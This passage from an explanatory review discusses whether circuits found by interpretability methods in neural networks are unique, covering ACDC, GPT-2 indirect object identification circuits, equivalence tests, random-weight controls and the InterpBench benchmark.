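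The search method can create such differences by itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an automated method that tests connections one by one and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two connections is enough to preserve the output, ACDC drops the one it tests first and must then keep the other. A slight change in the examples can change which connection it keeps, even though the network is the same.

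The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this. Their negative result for word frequency is fairly convincing, but it covers one narrow task and a smaller study of grammatical agreement. The models could also still differ at a finer level, such as within a single component.

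Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments on GPT-2. They searched for circuits repeatedly, penalizing the reuse of connections from earlier ones. Two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Over 20 runs, the circuits had 11 connections in common. They conclude that a circuit is a real mechanism for the task but not the only one.

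However, some of their results support the idea of a common core. Those 11 connections alone were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two lowered accuracy from 100% to about 31%. The network therefore relied heavily on this small group, although the circuits around it hardly overlapped. Chen and colleagues reply that the core is not essential for every version of the task. When they split the sentences into two types by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each type without any of the three connections.

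Mahale also tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable, using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples, but chance alone would give about 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different ways. The low kappa is good evidence that the circuits fail on different sentences. It is weaker evidence that they succeed in different ways, because two circuits could compute the right name in the same way and still make unrelated errors after losing different supporting connections. Mahale's circuits also varied far more in size and accuracy than those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, so each finding may be right for the circuits studied.

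In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare networks' computations without identifying what those computations are. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other at least as closely as it resembles its own variants.

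Sun and Toneva tested this method on networks built to check whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the built-in algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same algorithm scored high, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, and sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The method detected degrees of similarity that a count of shared connections could miss. For language models, though, they had to rely on published circuits to decide which components they could safely change. If those circuits are incomplete, some variants may not preserve the algorithm.

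### Usefulness and stricter criteria

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If several circuits each help people predict and control a network, people could use whichever is most convenient.

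This works only as long as the explanations agree about the result of what the user wants to do. In the bankruptcy example, the circuit containing only neuron A and the one containing only neuron B predict every decision equally well, so someone who only wants to predict decisions can use either. But if a bank relied on the first circuit and disabled A to prevent refusals, the network would keep refusing people because of B. To stop the refusals, the bank would need to know about both neurons.

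Stricter criteria can reduce the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues ran one search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next word. The search still didn't settle on a single circuit, but the greater overlap suggests that part of the variety came from an easy test.

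Choosing the simplest circuit helps less. It couldn't separate A from B, and Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks either. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, or requiring a reason for anything it leaves out.

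*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating in advance which interventions an explanation should predict the effects of, and reporting every explanation that predicts them correctly. When some explanation predicts all the effects exactly, testing more interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

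The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heatmaps. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans of a dead salmon found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Some methods that look inside networks, including circuit searches, also produce plausible results for networks with random weights.

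### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can also test circuit methods on networks whose algorithm they already know, much as others planted watermarks to test attributions. A program called Tracr translates a short piece of code into a transformer. The transformer is certain to follow the code, but most of its weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train more realistic networks to follow a known algorithm. During training, they swap activations between inputs, as in causal alignment, and penalise the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. Components outside the intended circuit can still affect the answer, so the researchers also swap activations in those components and penalise any change in the output. The published collection has 86 networks.

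They ran five search methods on 16 of them and scored how well each separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as a method based on Integrated Gradients. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and one of those three.

The ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training had made the gradients very small, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Components outside the intended circuits may also affect the output. They had no effect when the researchers replaced their activations with averages, but some did when the researchers used zeros instead. The networks they tested are also tiny, and each performs a single task.

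Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks depend on the assumption that each task has one correct circuit. That assumption is reasonable for the test networks, because Gupta and colleagues trained them with a penalty to keep components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so a language model may have many circuits for the same task, and a method that finds the only circuit in a test network may find just one of them.
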